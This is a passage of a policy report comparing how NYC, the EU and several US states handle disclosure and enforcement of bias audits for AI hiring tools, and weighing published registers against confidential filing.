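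The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few, partly because complaints did not reach the right people. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never got through to the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. The city's review therefore depended on outsiders finding the audits first. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the HireVue reports with matching results, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

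The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully every potential problem the Comptroller had identified. It said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because evidence of non-compliance is hard to see under this law.

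Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, now runs the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advises companies to reassess how they comply with the rules the department enforces. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. So far, no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

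### The EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers prepare most of their evidence for public authorities. The Act's high-risk category includes software for hiring, credit scoring and access to education. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those biases.

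Developers must also complete a technical file before selling the system. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, which include the testing procedure, the main characteristics of the test data, the measures used to look for discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports. Developers must also record how accurate the system is for the particular groups of people customers will use it on.

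A fairness auditor would learn much more from a good file than from a New York summary. But the developer keeps the file for ten years and shows it to authorities that ask. The public gets a shorter entry in an EU database, with details such as the system's purpose. Customers get instructions for use, which have to cover performance for particular groups only where appropriate.

Most developers can also assess their own compliance. The Act does not require an outside body to check the file for a hiring, education or credit system before the system goes on sale. It does require this check for biometric systems, such as face recognition, unless the developer has fully applied recognised European standards. An authority can investigate later, but it has to choose which of many files to examine.

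Like New York, the EU sets no maximum gap between groups. A draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, should give developers more detailed instructions. Without a finished standard, two developers could reasonably disagree about what counts as an appropriate bias check, and each could declare that it had complied.

There are no results to study yet. This year's amendments to the Act postponed the duties for hiring, credit and similar systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Developers of AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

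### US state and federal rules

Other US jurisdictions have mostly chosen notices over published audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes Illinois as one example. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. They must also tell employees when they use AI for such decisions, but the state has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain.

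Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees the name and purpose of a tool, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data came from. They won't have to commission an audit, but courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test their tools, though an employer could run several tests in private and submit only the most favourable result.

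California employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. Regulators or plaintiffs may be able to use this data to examine how a tool treated past applicants, but the public still sees no results. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's rules for employers as increasingly complex.

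In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against unintended disparities. A year later the Justice Department called the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. An employer that posts a bad audit in New York therefore has less to fear from federal agencies than it did in 2023. It could still face private lawsuits, so the change may not persuade many employers to publish.

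### Could an outsider recompute the result?

| Place | What employers or developers disclose | What officials or courts may see | Could an outsider recompute a fairness result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Applicants, rates and impact ratios by group | Records the city demands in an investigation | The ratios, but not the counts behind them |
| European Union, from December 2027 | A database entry, and instructions for customers | The technical file, including test reports | No |
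| Illinois | A notice to employees that the employer uses AI | Evidence in a discrimination case | No |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | A notice describing the tool and its data | Bias tests that an employer offers as evidence | No |
| California | No test results | Records from the past four years | No |

New York comes closest, and its published counts are more useful than they may look. The rule's own worked example contains a mistake that anyone can find by adding up the figures. It describes a tool that screens résumés:

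| Hispanic applicants in the city's example | Applied | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table by race | 408 | 204 | 50.0% |
| Table by race and sex, men and women added together | 395 | 172 | 43.5% |
| Difference | 13 | 32 | |

The first table has 13 more applicants than the second, perhaps because their sex was unknown, but it has 32 more people selected, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 in the first table and 0.84 in the second. The figures for every other racial group match.

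Counts also show how reliable a ratio is. The lowest ratio in the same example is 0.79, for Native American women, based on 7 selections among 17 applicants. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. A reader who saw only the ratio might have accused the tool of bias over a difference of one selection.

These checks test the auditor's arithmetic, but they can't show whether the tool actually selected 204 Hispanic applicants, whether the auditor left out a month with unfavorable results, or what happened in each job. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. They recorded the figures as published, because correcting them was outside the scope of their study and might have raised more questions than it answered. A reader without the underlying records can't tell which figure is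 wrong.

### Publication or confidential filing

An employer could instead file its evidence confidentially with a regulator. The strongest reason for this is that compulsory publication seems to have produced few reports, and those may be the flattering ones. If a bad result went only to a regulator, an employer would have less reason to avoid the audit or hide the result. The filing could also include each applicant's score, group and job title, so the regulator could recompute every ratio at the cutoff the employer used. Publishing the same records could expose individuals, especially in a job with only one or two applicants from a small group, and might reveal how the tool works.

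Confidential filing depends too heavily on the regulator. New York's regulator found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. If employers had sent their audits only to the city, researchers could not have discovered the random scores, the repeated results or the reports that disappeared, and applicants would have had to trust an agency that was barely checking. Companies can also influence a regulator more easily when nobody else can see the evidence. Confidentiality would not remove the legal risk entirely either, since a plaintiff might persuade a court to order the file's release.

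A law could require employers to register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and require the regulator to publish every audit in one place, in a format that software can read, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Earlier versions would stay available, so nobody could overwrite a bad year's results. The US government already runs a similar register, the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, for financial audits of organisations that spend federal grants.

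Under such a system, the public summary could give counts for each group in every job with enough applicants, along with the tool's version and the dates of the data. The individual records and the code would go to the regulator, which could let approved researchers rerun the analysis under a confidentiality agreement. Readers could then check the arithmetic, and someone independent of the employer could check the counts.

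A register of audits would not end null compliance, because employers that consider their tools exempt would still file nothing. Lawmakers could address this by requiring every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file a short statement. An employer claiming an exemption would have to name the tool and explain how much weight it gives the output. This would add paperwork for companies whose tools are harmless, but a regulator would know how many audits to expect.

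Legal risk is harder to reduce. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body protects employers from liability when they publish an audit that a city or state requires. Full protection would encourage honest reporting, but it would also prevent applicants from using the best evidence that a tool had discriminated against them. A narrower rule could reduce government fines for employers that report a gap promptly and correct it, while leaving applicants free to sue for compensation. Employers with large gaps would still have a reason not to report them, so the regulator would need to inspect some employers without waiting for a complaint.
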